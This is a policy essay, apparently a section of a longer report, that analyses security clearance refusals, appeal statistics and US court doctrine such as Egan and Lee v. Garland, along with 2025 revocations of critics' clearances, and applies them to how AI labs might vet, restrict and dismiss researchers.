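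Intelligence agencies once published refusal rates, though not appeal results. In 2015 the CIA refused 8.5 per cent of new cases, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency 7.0 per cent and the NSA 6.1 per cent. The FBI and the State Department each refused 0.1 per cent, but both could drop an applicant at an earlier stage and leave the case out of the clearance figures, so they weren't necessarily more lenient. An AI lab could report a similarly low refusal rate by rejecting people for "fit" before vetting began.

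The government later removed the agencies' names from these reports and then blanked out the refusal figures. Congress has required a count of unfavourable decisions since December 2019, but the count goes to four committees and need not be made public. The underlying records may also be too inaccurate for a reliable count. In late 2025 GAO found that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had reported 839 Top Secret decisions for contractors in one quarter, while its case files showed 142.

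Some cases are missing from the statistics because no one ever decides them. In the early 1990s GAO's *Security Clearances* reported that 70 per cent of service members who had lost access for security reasons never got a decision from the offices responsible, so their clearances stayed suspended. Similarly, a lab could keep a researcher "temporarily" away from model weights for two years and report no refusals.

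### Port workers and missing court records

American port workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) to enter secure areas without an escort. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issues it after checking criminal records, immigration status and intelligence databases. The TWIC shows how missing information can lead to large numbers of refusals, although it is not a security clearance.

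FBI records can list an arrest without its outcome, as about half did in 2006. If the arrest was for a disqualifying crime, TSA writes to the worker, who then has 60 days to prove that it did not end in a disqualifying conviction. A worker who can't get the papers from a distant courthouse in time, or who doesn't understand the letter, loses the credential, even though TSA has no evidence of guilt and the government has better access to the records.

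TSA distinguishes two kinds of challenge. In an appeal, the worker argues that the agency has the facts wrong, for example because a court dismissed the charge. In a waiver request, the worker accepts the conviction but offers evidence that they are no longer a danger, such as a steady work record or completed treatment. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group that helped workers with these challenges, reported in 2009 that TSA had sent initial refusals to tens of thousands of people, and that most of those who appealed or sought a waiver succeeded.

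Success on that scale is strong evidence that the records were bad, but it doesn't show that most of the initial refusals were mistakes, because workers with a dismissed charge had an obvious reason to appeal that workers with a real conviction lacked. It is also a poor guide to cases based on intelligence. Those can depend on whether a friendship is innocent, which no registry can settle the way a court record settles whether a judge dismissed a charge.

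In TSA intelligence cases, the worker can ask for review by an administrative law judge, who may read classified evidence in private. Either side can then appeal the result to a TSA official, who makes the final decision.

### What counts as a mistake?

TSA's distinction between appeals and waivers is useful because a challenge can succeed for several reasons. The official may have misread evidence already in the file, or the file may have lacked a fact that only the person could supply, as when William Greene explained that he had visited the Soviet embassy to sell his company's products. In other cases, the refusal was right, but the person has since changed.

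An Energy Department case may be an example of such a change. Police arrested someone for drink-driving in November 2023, and a psychologist working for the department concluded that the person drank, habitually or in binges, to the point of impaired judgement. In January 2025 a judge restored the person's access, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Summary of Decisions* (2025) for that week. If the person had stopped drinking in between, both the suspension and the restoration could have been correct.

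An auditor can sort reversals by whether the deciding fact existed before the refusal. A payslip from before the refusal can show that the agency was wrong about the person, even if its decision was reasonable on the papers it had. If the agency reversed its decision because the person later paid off a debt, that doesn't show the original refusal was a mistake.

This matters for AI labs because their cases are unlike most clearance cases. Of the 486 contractor refusals that Jones reports for 2017, 378 involved money and only 33 involved foreign influence. This sample is not typical, since everyone in it had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016. But the largest category in the Energy Department's hearings was alcohol, and its judges see many medical reports and tax returns. An overall reversal rate from either place would mostly measure how well people recover from debt and drinking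 problems.

People refused over foreign ties usually can't change the facts behind the refusal, such as a brother's job or an old conference trip, so a reversal is more likely to mean that the refusal was a mistake. There are exceptions, such as when a relative retires from a government post. A lab or agency should publish reversals by type of concern, because a combined rate could include many people who had paid their debts, which would obscure how many refusals over foreign ties were mistakes.

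### The refusals nobody appealed

Even an accurate reversal rate covers only the people who appealed. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people and 100 of them appeal. The appeal body decides all 100 cases correctly, overturning 30 refusals and upholding 70. The reversal rate is 30 per cent.

Nobody has checked the other 900. If all of those refusals were right, the agency made 30 mistakes in 1,000, or 3 per cent. If all of them were wrong, it made 930, or 93 per cent. In general, the share of wrong refusals is

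(30 + 900*q*) / 1,000,

where *q* is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong.

| Unappealed refusals that were wrong (*q*) | Wrong refusals overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 93% |

The reversal rate equals the true error rate only if the people who appealed were as likely to have a good case as those who didn't. An agency can argue that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than the reversal rate. A refused applicant can answer that many wrongly refused people don't appeal because they can't afford a lawyer, have found another job, or don't know what they are supposed to have done. Both arguments are plausible, and the reversal rate doesn't show which effect is larger. The applicant's argument is stronger when the agency withholds its grounds, because someone who can't see the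 mistake has little reason to expect to win.

A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the agency rarely errs, that the appeal body defers to it, or that the people with the best cases gave up. Real appeal bodies also make mistakes. If ten of the 70 upheld refusals were wrong, every figure in the table's second column would rise by one percentage point.

The agency can find out much more by reviewing some of the 900 itself. Suppose it picks 100 at random, and independent reviewers examine each one with the whole file and the person's answer. They find that 10 were wrong. The best estimate is then that 90 of the 900 were wrong, which with the 30 reversals makes 120 in 1,000, or 12 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for *q* is

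0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100),

or about 4 to 16 per cent. The overall share of wrong refusals therefore lies between about 7 and 17 per cent, where before it could have been anywhere from 3 to 93. If the agency reviewed 300 cases and again found one in ten wrong, the range would shrink to about 9 to 15 per cent. The first 100 reviews do most of the work.

The sample has to be random, because the agency's own officials might choose to reopen the files they felt sure about. The reviewers also need to hear from the people concerned, some of whom won't reply. Suppose 20 of the 100 don't, and the reviewers find eight wrong refusals among the other 80. The refusals of the missing 20 could all be right or all be wrong, so *q* for the sample lies between 8 and 28 per cent and the overall share between about 10 and 28 per cent, before allowing for chance. Chasing up those 20 people would improve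 the estimate more than adding another 100 who might not reply either.

If an agency sends secret recommendations to AI labs and nobody can appeal, there are no reversals to put into the formula, and the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A random review would then be the only source of information about mistakes. If the reviewers also wrote to some people whom the agency had approved, and asked everyone they wrote to for the same records, a spy who received a letter could not infer from it that the agency had noticed anything.

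## What courts will and will not review

People who lose an appeal inside the government, or never get one, can try to sue. American judges will sometimes examine how officials reached a clearance decision, but they almost never ask whether it was right. This distinction comes mainly from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a labourer at a naval base.

### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Thomas Egan's job at the Trident Naval Refit Facility in Bremerton, Washington, required a security clearance. In 1983 the Navy told him it intended to deny him the clearance. It cited his convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier firearms convictions he had left off his application, and a past drinking problem. Egan answered that he had served his sentences and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. The Navy denied the clearance, an internal appeal board upheld the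 decision, and he lost the job.

Dismissed civil servants can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, as Sherry Chen did. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Egan wanted the board to decide whether the Navy had good grounds for refusing him a clearance. Justice Blackmun, writing for a five-to-three majority of the Supreme Court, held that the board had no authority to do so.

Justice Blackmun thought that the Constitution, by making the president commander in chief, gave the president power to control access to national security information, whether or not Congress had passed a law about it. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and the government grants one only when that is clearly consistent with national security. An official who refuses a clearance is predicting what a person might do later, perhaps under pressure, not convicting them of anything. Blackmun thought that outsiders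 without security expertise could not sensibly decide how much risk of error to accept in such predictions. The board also normally makes an agency prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which would conflict with the rule that officials resolve doubts against the applicant.

Justice Byron White dissented, joined by two colleagues. Another statute let agencies quickly dismiss employees as security risks but gave those employees a hearing inside the agency. White did not believe Congress had meant to give employees dismissed under the ordinary procedure less protection, and he would have let the board examine the Navy's reasons.

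The majority still allowed the board to check whether the Navy had actually refused the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures. Egan had not claimed that the Navy discriminated against him or violated his constitutional rights, so the Court did not decide whether judges could hear such claims. Blackmun also wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress could allow more review.

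Officials have since used *Egan* to support much broader claims. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, argued that the case was originally about what Congress intended in a statute, and that the Court strayed from that question when it discussed the president's powers.

### How lower courts extended the ruling

Appeals courts soon applied *Egan* to discrimination claims. In *Ryan v. Reno* (1999), the government had refused clearances to applicants because they had lived abroad for a long time, and the applicants claimed national-origin discrimination under Title VII. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, would not hear the claim. To decide whether the stated reason was a pretext, the court would have had to judge whether living abroad was a good reason to refuse a clearance, and it thought *Egan* ruled that out. Many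 foreign-born AI researchers who have become citizens would have the same problem.

Other appeals courts agreed. In an opinion by Wynn (2022), the Fourth Circuit rejected the claims of Nathan Mowery, who said he had been denied a clearance for an assignment at the CIA because of religious discrimination and retaliation.

Delay can have the same effect as a refusal. US Citizenship and Immigration Services withdrew a job offer after the applicant had spent a year without a clearance. He said the agency had deliberately delayed the clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to HRD's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance*. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit rejected his claim but called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", as Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported.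 The government can usually waive a limit of this kind, whereas a judge must enforce a jurisdictional limit even if neither side mentions it.

The Federal Circuit went furthest, applying *Egan* in *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013) to two employees who did not need access to classified information. Rhonda Conyers was an accounting technician and Devon Northover worked for the military's grocery stores. The Defense Department had classed their jobs as sensitive and decided that neither was eligible to stay in them. A majority of the full court reasoned that people without access to secrets can still harm national security, and suggested that someone might infer from a store's stocks of sunglasses or rehydration products where a unit was about to go.

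In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), the D.C. Circuit also let employees challenge questions about drug use and mental health on constitutional grounds. It allowed the challenge because the alleged harm came from having to answer, regardless of what the government then decided about their clearances. The employees lost those claims on the merits.

In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a Black FBI official in Saudi Arabia who had converted to Islam said colleagues had triggered a security investigation of him out of prejudice and in retaliation. The court ruled that he could sue if a colleague had knowingly reported something false. It treated a tip from an ordinary employee differently from the judgement of a trained security official. He later lost because he could not prove that the colleague knew the report was false, but the ruling allows a court to examine a malicious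 tip without deciding whether the person is a security risk.

### Webster v. Doe

Less than four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court decided the case of a CIA technician known in court papers as John Doe. In 1982 he told a CIA security officer that he was gay. The agency's director dismissed him under a 1947 law that let the director remove anyone when he considered it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States".

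The Court ruled in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that this wording gave judges no standard for deciding whether the director had used his discretion well. But it let Doe argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims and barring them from every court would raise a serious constitutional question. The trial judge could protect CIA methods by limiting what Doe's lawyers saw. Courts considered Doe's case before he finally lost in 1993.

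*Webster* and *Egan* are hard to reconcile. On one reading, judges may hear constitutional claims about clearances even when statutory ones fail, because *Egan* involved only a statute. On the other, *Webster* does not extend to clearances, because it concerned a power to dismiss staff that Congress had given the CIA director, while clearances depend on the president's own constitutional power. For 36 years the D.C. Circuit avoided choosing between these readings.

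### Lee v. Garland

In *Lee v. Garland* (Katsas, 2024), a unanimous three-judge panel chose the second reading. Jason Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, joined the FBI in 2003 and became an intelligence officer with a Top Secret clearance. He failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014, and the FBI revoked his clearance. He appealed to a Justice Department committee, which ordered a third test in 2018.

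Before that test, Lee admitted he had been a source for articles criticising the FBI's polygraph practices. The test ended when he refused to say more about what he had told the journalists. The committee upheld the revocation, citing deception in the last test, possible deception or countermeasures in the earlier ones, and his refusal to answer. The FBI then dismissed him. Lee alleged that examiners had asked him a series of questions about his knowledge of and exposure to Chinese dialects.

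| Claim | What Lee alleged | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | The revocation resulted from race and national-origin discrimination in the polygraphs, and from retaliation for earlier complaints | It attacked the basis for the revocation, which *Egan* and *Ryan* put out of reach |
| Due process, Fifth Amendment | The reasons were untrue and a pretext, and the revocation damaged his reputation and career | The court would have had to judge whether the polygraph results were good enough evidence |
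| Equal protection, Fifth Amendment | Examiners treated him differently because of his Chinese ancestry | The court would have had to decide whether questions about dialects were relevant to security |
| Free speech, First Amendment | The last examiner failed him for talking to the media | It attacked the basis for the revocation, and the law does not allow damages for this kind of claim against federal officials |
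| Damages against two officials | The examiner and the committee's chair had violated his Fifth Amendment rights | Lee could not avoid the bar by suing individuals over the same conduct |

Lee tried to avoid *Egan* by saying he was challenging only the polygraphs. But a federal employee has 45 days to take a discrimination complaint to a counsellor, and Lee had missed that deadline for each test. A failed polygraph also might not count as an employment decision under Title VII. He met the deadline for challenging the revocation itself, but *Egan* barred that challenge.

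On the constitutional claims, Katsas relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some issues entirely to the president or Congress. He reasoned that the Constitution assigns clearance decisions to the president, and that judges have no workable standard for assessing qualities such as loyalty and sound judgement, at least where Congress has not supplied one.

The court never decided whether the FBI had discriminated. Because the case ended before any evidence came in, the judges had to assume that Lee's factual allegations were true, and he still lost. Someone in Lee's position would probably lose in that court even with an email from an examiner admitting prejudice. *National Security or Nothing to See*, Singh's essay about clearances as a means of executive overreach, opens with Lee's case.

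The Third Circuit had reached a similar result for different reasons in *El-Ganayni v. Department of Energy* (2010). Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American physicist, worked at a nuclear laboratory that a private company ran for the government. He had publicly criticised the FBI and American foreign policy. The Energy Department revoked his clearance and denied him the usual hearing on national security grounds. The court agreed that it could hear constitutional claims about the process, but El-Ganayni lost because he could not show that his speech had caused the revocation without asking the court to weigh the department's real reasons.

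A challenge to a general policy may have a better chance than a claim about one person's file. The D.C. Circuit (2017) rejected a suit by an FBI agent named Gill, who had lost his clearance after looking up sensitive information for personal reasons. Judge David Tatel, concurring, wrote that *Egan* would not bar Gill's claim if he could show that the government had a policy or practice of treating Muslims or naturalised citizens differently. The other judges did not adopt this view, and *Lee* did not settle the question. A researcher would need comparisons between groups to prove such a practice, and agencies rarely publish them.

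### Clearances as punishment since 2025

Since returning to office in 2025, President Trump has ordered officials to revoke the security clearances of several critics and opponents. In August 2025 his administration said it was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*.

#### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

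Chris Krebs ran the government's cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election. Trump dismissed him that November after he said the election had been secure. On 9 April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held. It also ordered them to suspend, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne, the security company where he then worked.

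The White House justified the order by accusing Krebs of abusing his office to censor speech. It did not accuse his colleagues of anything. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its staff held clearances. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order on his own, but neither he nor the company seems to have sued, so no court has ruled on it.

The treatment of Krebs's colleagues is the more worrying part for AI labs. If the NSA made clearances compulsory for cryptography research, a president who quarrelled with one executive could stop a lab's whole team from working.

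#### The law firms

In March and April 2025, Trump issued orders against four large law firms: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to government buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four judges in Washington struck the orders down in May and June. Judge Howell wrote in the first ruling, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), that no president had issued such orders against a law firm before.

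The government appealed. Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports that on 2 March 2026 the government told the appeals court it would drop the cases, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue. At the hearing on 14 May, the government's lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason for it. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* lists race, religion and the person's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe as examples.

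That position follows fairly directly from *Lee*. If judges may not ask about the motive for revoking a clearance, they cannot consider whether it was bribery or prejudice. Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that Trump had skipped the careful 13-part analysis the executive branch normally makes of each person. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reported that the judges questioned whether the orders were a defensible use of the president's power over clearances.

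#### Mark Zaid

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence staff, had held a clearance for more than 20 years. One of his clients made the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" at a rally and later suggested that someone should sue him, perhaps for treason. In March 2025 Trump issued a memorandum ordering agencies to revoke Zaid's clearance. They did so without assessing him, and the director of national intelligence publicly accused him and others of having "abused public trust for political purposes".

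In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Zaid on 23 December. He accepted that a court cannot review an individual assessment, but found that the government had not made one. The memorandum relied on the "national interest" and did not mention national security. Ali noted that in *Egan* the government had told the Supreme Court that the board could check whether an agency had followed its own procedures.

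Ali found that Zaid was likely to win on his claims that the government had retaliated against him for his legal work, denied him due process in taking away his liberty to pursue his career, and interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer. For the due process claim, Zaid had to show that the government had damaged his reputation and had either changed his legal status or shut him out of his profession. The public accusations against him showed the damage to his reputation, which losing a clearance does not show by itself.

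The government argued on appeal that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch and that judges may not second-guess them, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). It agreed to obey the injunction in the meantime, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. The D.C. Circuit heard Zaid's case on the same day as the law firms' cases. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* expected a decision within weeks, but the trial judges' rulings are still the latest known in all five cases.

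Courts would not review the decision against Lee, who went through three polygraphs and an appeal, but a judge could review the one against Zaid because he had no assessment at all. If the appeals court keeps this distinction, officials who want to punish someone have a reason to conduct a token assessment first. They could open a file, note a doubt under one of the guidelines and let the person reply. The decision would then look much more like the one in *Lee*, even if the motive was still to punish.

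### When a private employer dismisses someone

An engineer who loses her clearance usually loses a job that requires one. If she sues her employer for discrimination, the company can argue that it had no choice, relying on Title VII's national security exception. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, applies the same exception to government staff. EEOC (2026) repeated that the commission will not review the substance of an agency's clearance decision.

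Under *Egan*, courts may also refuse to review a decision made by a company. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), Boeing had refused an employee unescorted access to its work on the president's aircraft. The Tenth Circuit would not review the refusal because the Air Force had delegated to Boeing its authority over access.

An employee has a better case when challenging how the employer used the clearance decision. Raytheon dismissed Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, after the government refused him a clearance. He did not dispute the refusal, but said that Raytheon had kept non-Iranian engineers after they lost their clearances. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2011 that a court could decide whether the clearance was a genuine requirement of the job, and sent his case back for trial. *Zeinali v. Raytheon* is particularly useful to AI researchers because the Ninth Circuit covers California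 and Zeinali sued under California's discrimination law.

A lab that told all its staff to get clearances, but made exceptions for some who failed, would have to explain to a court why it chose those people. It could not justify the choice by citing the government's clearance decisions.

### Advice to a lab when no clearance is involved

Suppose an agency privately advises a lab to keep a researcher away from its model weights. The weights are unclassified, the researcher has no clearance, and the lab follows the advice. No reported ruling seems to settle whether a court would treat that advice like a clearance decision.

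The government would probably rely on *Conyers*, in which the Federal Circuit applied *Egan* to people who did not handle classified information. It could also cite a recent case that Anthropic lost, in which a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding the company's Claude models from its supply chain on security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. But the judges reviewed that decision before accepting it. The decision also concerned what the Pentagon buys for itself, whereas advice to a lab concerns whom a private company employs and what it does with its own property.

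The researcher could answer that *Egan* depends on the president's power over government secrets, and that other courts have refused to extend it. In *Toy v. Holder* (2013), an FBI supervisor had barred Toy, a contractor's employee, from an FBI building. The Fifth Circuit held that *Egan* covers clearances but not access to buildings, which an official may withdraw for many reasons and with much less oversight. Toy still lost under Title VII's own security exception. Three years later, in *Hale v. Johnson*, the Sixth Circuit refused to apply *Egan* to a nuclear plant guard who had failed a lung test. An informal warning resembles the order in Toy's case more than a clearance decision, because no executive order requires the official who writes the warning to follow the adjudicative guidelines or hear the other side.

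Even if *Egan* did not apply, the researcher would have trouble finding someone to sue, since the lab would point to the agency's warning and the agency would say it had only given advice. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, normally requires a plaintiff to challenge a final decision with legal consequences, and the lab was free to ignore the agency's advice.

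A due process claim would face the test that Zaid passed. Being shut out of the leading labs might count as losing a career, but the researcher would also need to show damage to reputation. The D.C. Circuit has held that refusing a clearance on unspecified grounds does not imply disloyalty. It has also found stigma where a government employer had allegedly passed accusations of dishonesty about a former employee to prospective employers, including private ones. An agency may therefore face a stronger claim if it tells three labs "she passed code to a foreign service" than if it says only "we advise against access", so agencies have a legal reason to be vague.

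Researchers whom an agency targets for their opinions may have another claim. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. A researcher would have to prove that the agency threatened the lab, because officials are allowed to try to persuade companies.

The courts have not ruled on these claims, but existing cases suggest that judges would probably hear some of them and give considerable weight to the agency's security judgement. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court altogether. A researcher who never learns that the lab received a warning cannot bring any of these claims.

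### Whistleblowers whose clearance comes under attack

In 2014, Congress barred officials from revoking or refusing a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure of wrongdoing (50 U.S.C. 3341(j)). The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a violation of the law, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to the public. The employee must also disclose it to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general, the head of the agency or a supervisor in their chain of command. Talking to journalists, as Lee did, is not protected under this law.

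The employee appeals within the executive branch. If the disclosure contributed to the decision, the agency has to put things right unless it shows that it would have made the same decision anyway. This can include restoring the clearance and paying compensation. But the section does not allow the employee to take the case to court.

Katsas wrote in *Lee* that Congress had not attempted to restrict clearance decisions or make them reviewable. His point about review is fair, but his point about restriction is hard to reconcile with section 3341(j), which does restrict them. Someone who made a protected disclosure could argue that Congress has already told judges which motive is unlawful, though the bar on going to court would still be a serious obstacle.

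Congress later extended the protection to contractors' staff, so an engineer on an AI lab's classified contract could use it if she reported fraud on that contract to the agency's inspector general and then lost her clearance. It would not help most of her colleagues, because the section covers only decisions about access to classified information, not advice about model weights. Telling a lab's own safety team about a dangerous model is also unlikely to count as a disclosure to an approved recipient.

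California's 2025 law on frontier AI fills part of the gap. It forbids large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law binds the lab but not a federal agency that advises it. A manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could send the agency a damaging tip, wait for a warning and act on it. To prove retaliation, the critic would have to trace the warning back to the manager, and the agency would probably refuse to identify its source. If the government starts advising labs, Congress could extend section 3341(j) to cover the government's recommendations and any tips that led to them.

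### Should courts defer?

One argument for courts deferring to security agencies is expertise. A counterintelligence officer may know that a harmless-looking institute recruits for a foreign army, while a judge sees only a few such cases in a career. Another argument is secrecy, because a lawsuit can expose a source even when the government wins.

The strongest argument comes from the difference in harm. Let *p* be the chance that a person is a spy, *L* the damage if a spy gets access, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest person. Refusing does less expected harm when

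*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a spy would do 1,000 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, it is reasonable to refuse someone once the chance that they are a spy exceeds about 0.1 per cent. An official could therefore reasonably refuse someone who is almost certainly innocent. Ordinary standards of proof do not suit these decisions, because a judge who asked whether the person was more likely than not to be a spy would overturn nearly every refusal.

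But a judge could leave the threshold to the agency and still check the facts used to estimate *p*. It takes security judgement to decide how much risk to accept from an engineer whose brother works in a foreign ministry, but not to find out whether she has a brother. The executive branch already lets lawyers at DOHA overrule its security adjudicators, so it does not believe that only investigators can assess a file. The agency's expertise is also no reason for judges to ignore a corrupt or prejudiced motive, which they routinely look for in other employment cases.

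Secrecy is a better reason for special procedures than for denying review. In the no-fly cases, judges read classified evidence in private, and British tribunals use special advocates. Some cases would still be too dangerous to litigate, but the government can already ask a court to exclude the evidence under the state secrets privilege.

The difference in harm matters much less if the person has no access to the secrets until the case ends. Even then, a court could cancel a decision that rested on a false fact or an unlawful motive without granting access itself. It could send the case to a different official, who would remain free to refuse for a good reason. *Egan* allows Congress to authorize this kind of review. For AI labs, Congress could do so without taking away any of the president's existing power over classified information, because the weights belong to the companies.

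## Acting on an adverse finding and correcting it later

When a court overturns a bad decision, the employer has usually acted on it long before. William Greene, the engineer who lost his clearance over his former wife's friends, had been out of his old job for six years when the Supreme Court ruled for him. For most people, a court ruling matters less than what the employer does in the first few weeks, while it is still unsure, and whether anyone reviews the decision later.

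### Measures short of dismissal

An adverse finding gives a lab a reason to keep someone away from whatever they might steal, and the lab can usually do that without dismissing them.

| Measure | When it is enough | Cost to the researcher | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | The person can do useful work without the sensitive material, and technical controls can enforce the limit | Slower work, and colleagues may notice | Other staff take over some tasks |
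| Move the person to other work | The doubt will last, and the lab has a comparable post | Lost expertise, and perhaps a lost promotion | Retraining and a vacancy to fill |
| Suspend on pay, with a deadline | The lab suspects misconduct and fears the person could destroy evidence or take more | Worry and gossip, but no lost wages | Salary for no work |
| Seek more information | A document or an interview could settle the question, and the person can do little harm meanwhile | Questions about family and money | An investigator's time, and the risk of warning a spy |

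A lab can combine these measures, for example by cutting off a researcher's access to model weights on Monday, asking for bank records on Tuesday and deciding about the job a month later. Restricting access suits most doubts about foreign ties, where the lab worries about what someone might do under pressure. It is not enough when the lab suspects a person of something they could do without special access, such as recording meetings. The lab then has to keep that person out of the building until it knows more.

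Suspension protects the lab well but is expensive. The check at the hypothetical lab with 5,000 staff flagged about 254 people. At an average salary of $500,000, suspending all of them for 30 days would cost about $10 million in pay and leave the lab without a twentieth of its workforce. It makes more sense to suspend only the people suspected of misconduct and restrict access for the others who were flagged.

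Missing the deadline needs to have a consequence, or a suspension can last for years, as it did for the American service members who never got a decision on their clearances. A lab could let the person return to restricted work after 30 days unless a senior executive outside the security team approves one extension in writing. Dismissal is justified once the lab has established serious misconduct, or when a lasting risk rules out every job the lab could offer.

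### OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation. Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

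Aschenbrenner gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors stealing its models and research, and that human resources formally warned him after he raised his concerns with the board. He also said OpenAI told him these complaints were a reason for his dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The alleged leak was a document on safety and security planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive first, and that colleagues often shared drafts this way.

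OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information. A spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the researcher's security concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he described its security.

Both sides agree that he gave a document to outsiders and that OpenAI dismissed him. An outsider would have to read the document to know whether it was sensitive, and see the managers' messages to know why they acted. Even if the personnel file confirmed the earlier warning, it would show that the memo had got him into trouble, but not that it led to his dismissal. Both accounts could be partly true, since managers can have a valid reason to dismiss someone and also welcome the chance to do it.

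An independent reviewer could compare the document with what OpenAI had already published, and check what happened to other employees who had shared similar drafts. If they had kept their jobs, his account would be much more plausible. The reviewer could also ask whether a milder measure would have worked. If OpenAI thought he had misjudged what he could share, it could have required approval for anything he sent outside the company.

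Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay on the future of AI two months after leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 he was running a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion. His success is poor evidence that security dismissals do little harm, because he knew the allegation, could answer it in public, and did not need another lab to hire him for his new career.

### How a finding spreads

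Many employers confirm only a former employee's job title and dates because they fear a lawsuit. California forbids employers from misrepresenting a former employee to prevent them from getting another job, and the former employee can claim triple damages. But an employer can truthfully say that it dismissed a researcher after a security investigation and leave out that the researcher disputed the result.

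Labs might also share lists of people they have refused or dismissed. Suppose someone applies to five labs, each with a check that catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people, and that the checks' errors are unrelated.

| | Separate checks | First lab's refusal binds the others |
|---|---|---|
| An honest person cannot work at any lab | 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 20 |
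| A spy gets past at least one lab | 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67% | 20% |

Labs therefore have a good security reason to share their findings, though honest researchers are right to fear such sharing. In practice, the labs would make some of the same errors, so separate checks would help both honest people and spies less than the table suggests.

A foreign researcher who loses their job may also lose the right to stay in the country. The rules have generally given people on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, up to 60 days after their employment ends to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. A dispute over secret grounds will rarely finish in that time. Suspension on pay keeps the person employed while the lab investigates. If the finding came from a government agency, visa officials may have it too, and US law does not require a consulate to explain a refusal on security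 grounds.

A lab's silence can also harm a researcher in a field with few employers. Former colleagues notice that the researcher left suddenly and that the lab won't discuss it, and some will assume the worst. A neutral statement that both sides agree on would help, provided it is true.

A few limits would contain most of this damage while still letting labs warn each other:

- The lab passes on facts and the person's answer to them, and does not send a bare verdict.
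- The person can see the entry, apart from details that would identify a source.
- The receiving lab treats the entry as a reason to look more closely, and makes its own decision.
- Every entry has an expiry date, and the sender records who received it so that a correction can follow.

### Robert Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. On 29 June 1954 the commission announced that it had voted four to one to deny him access to restricted data (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have ended his access by letting the contract lapse.

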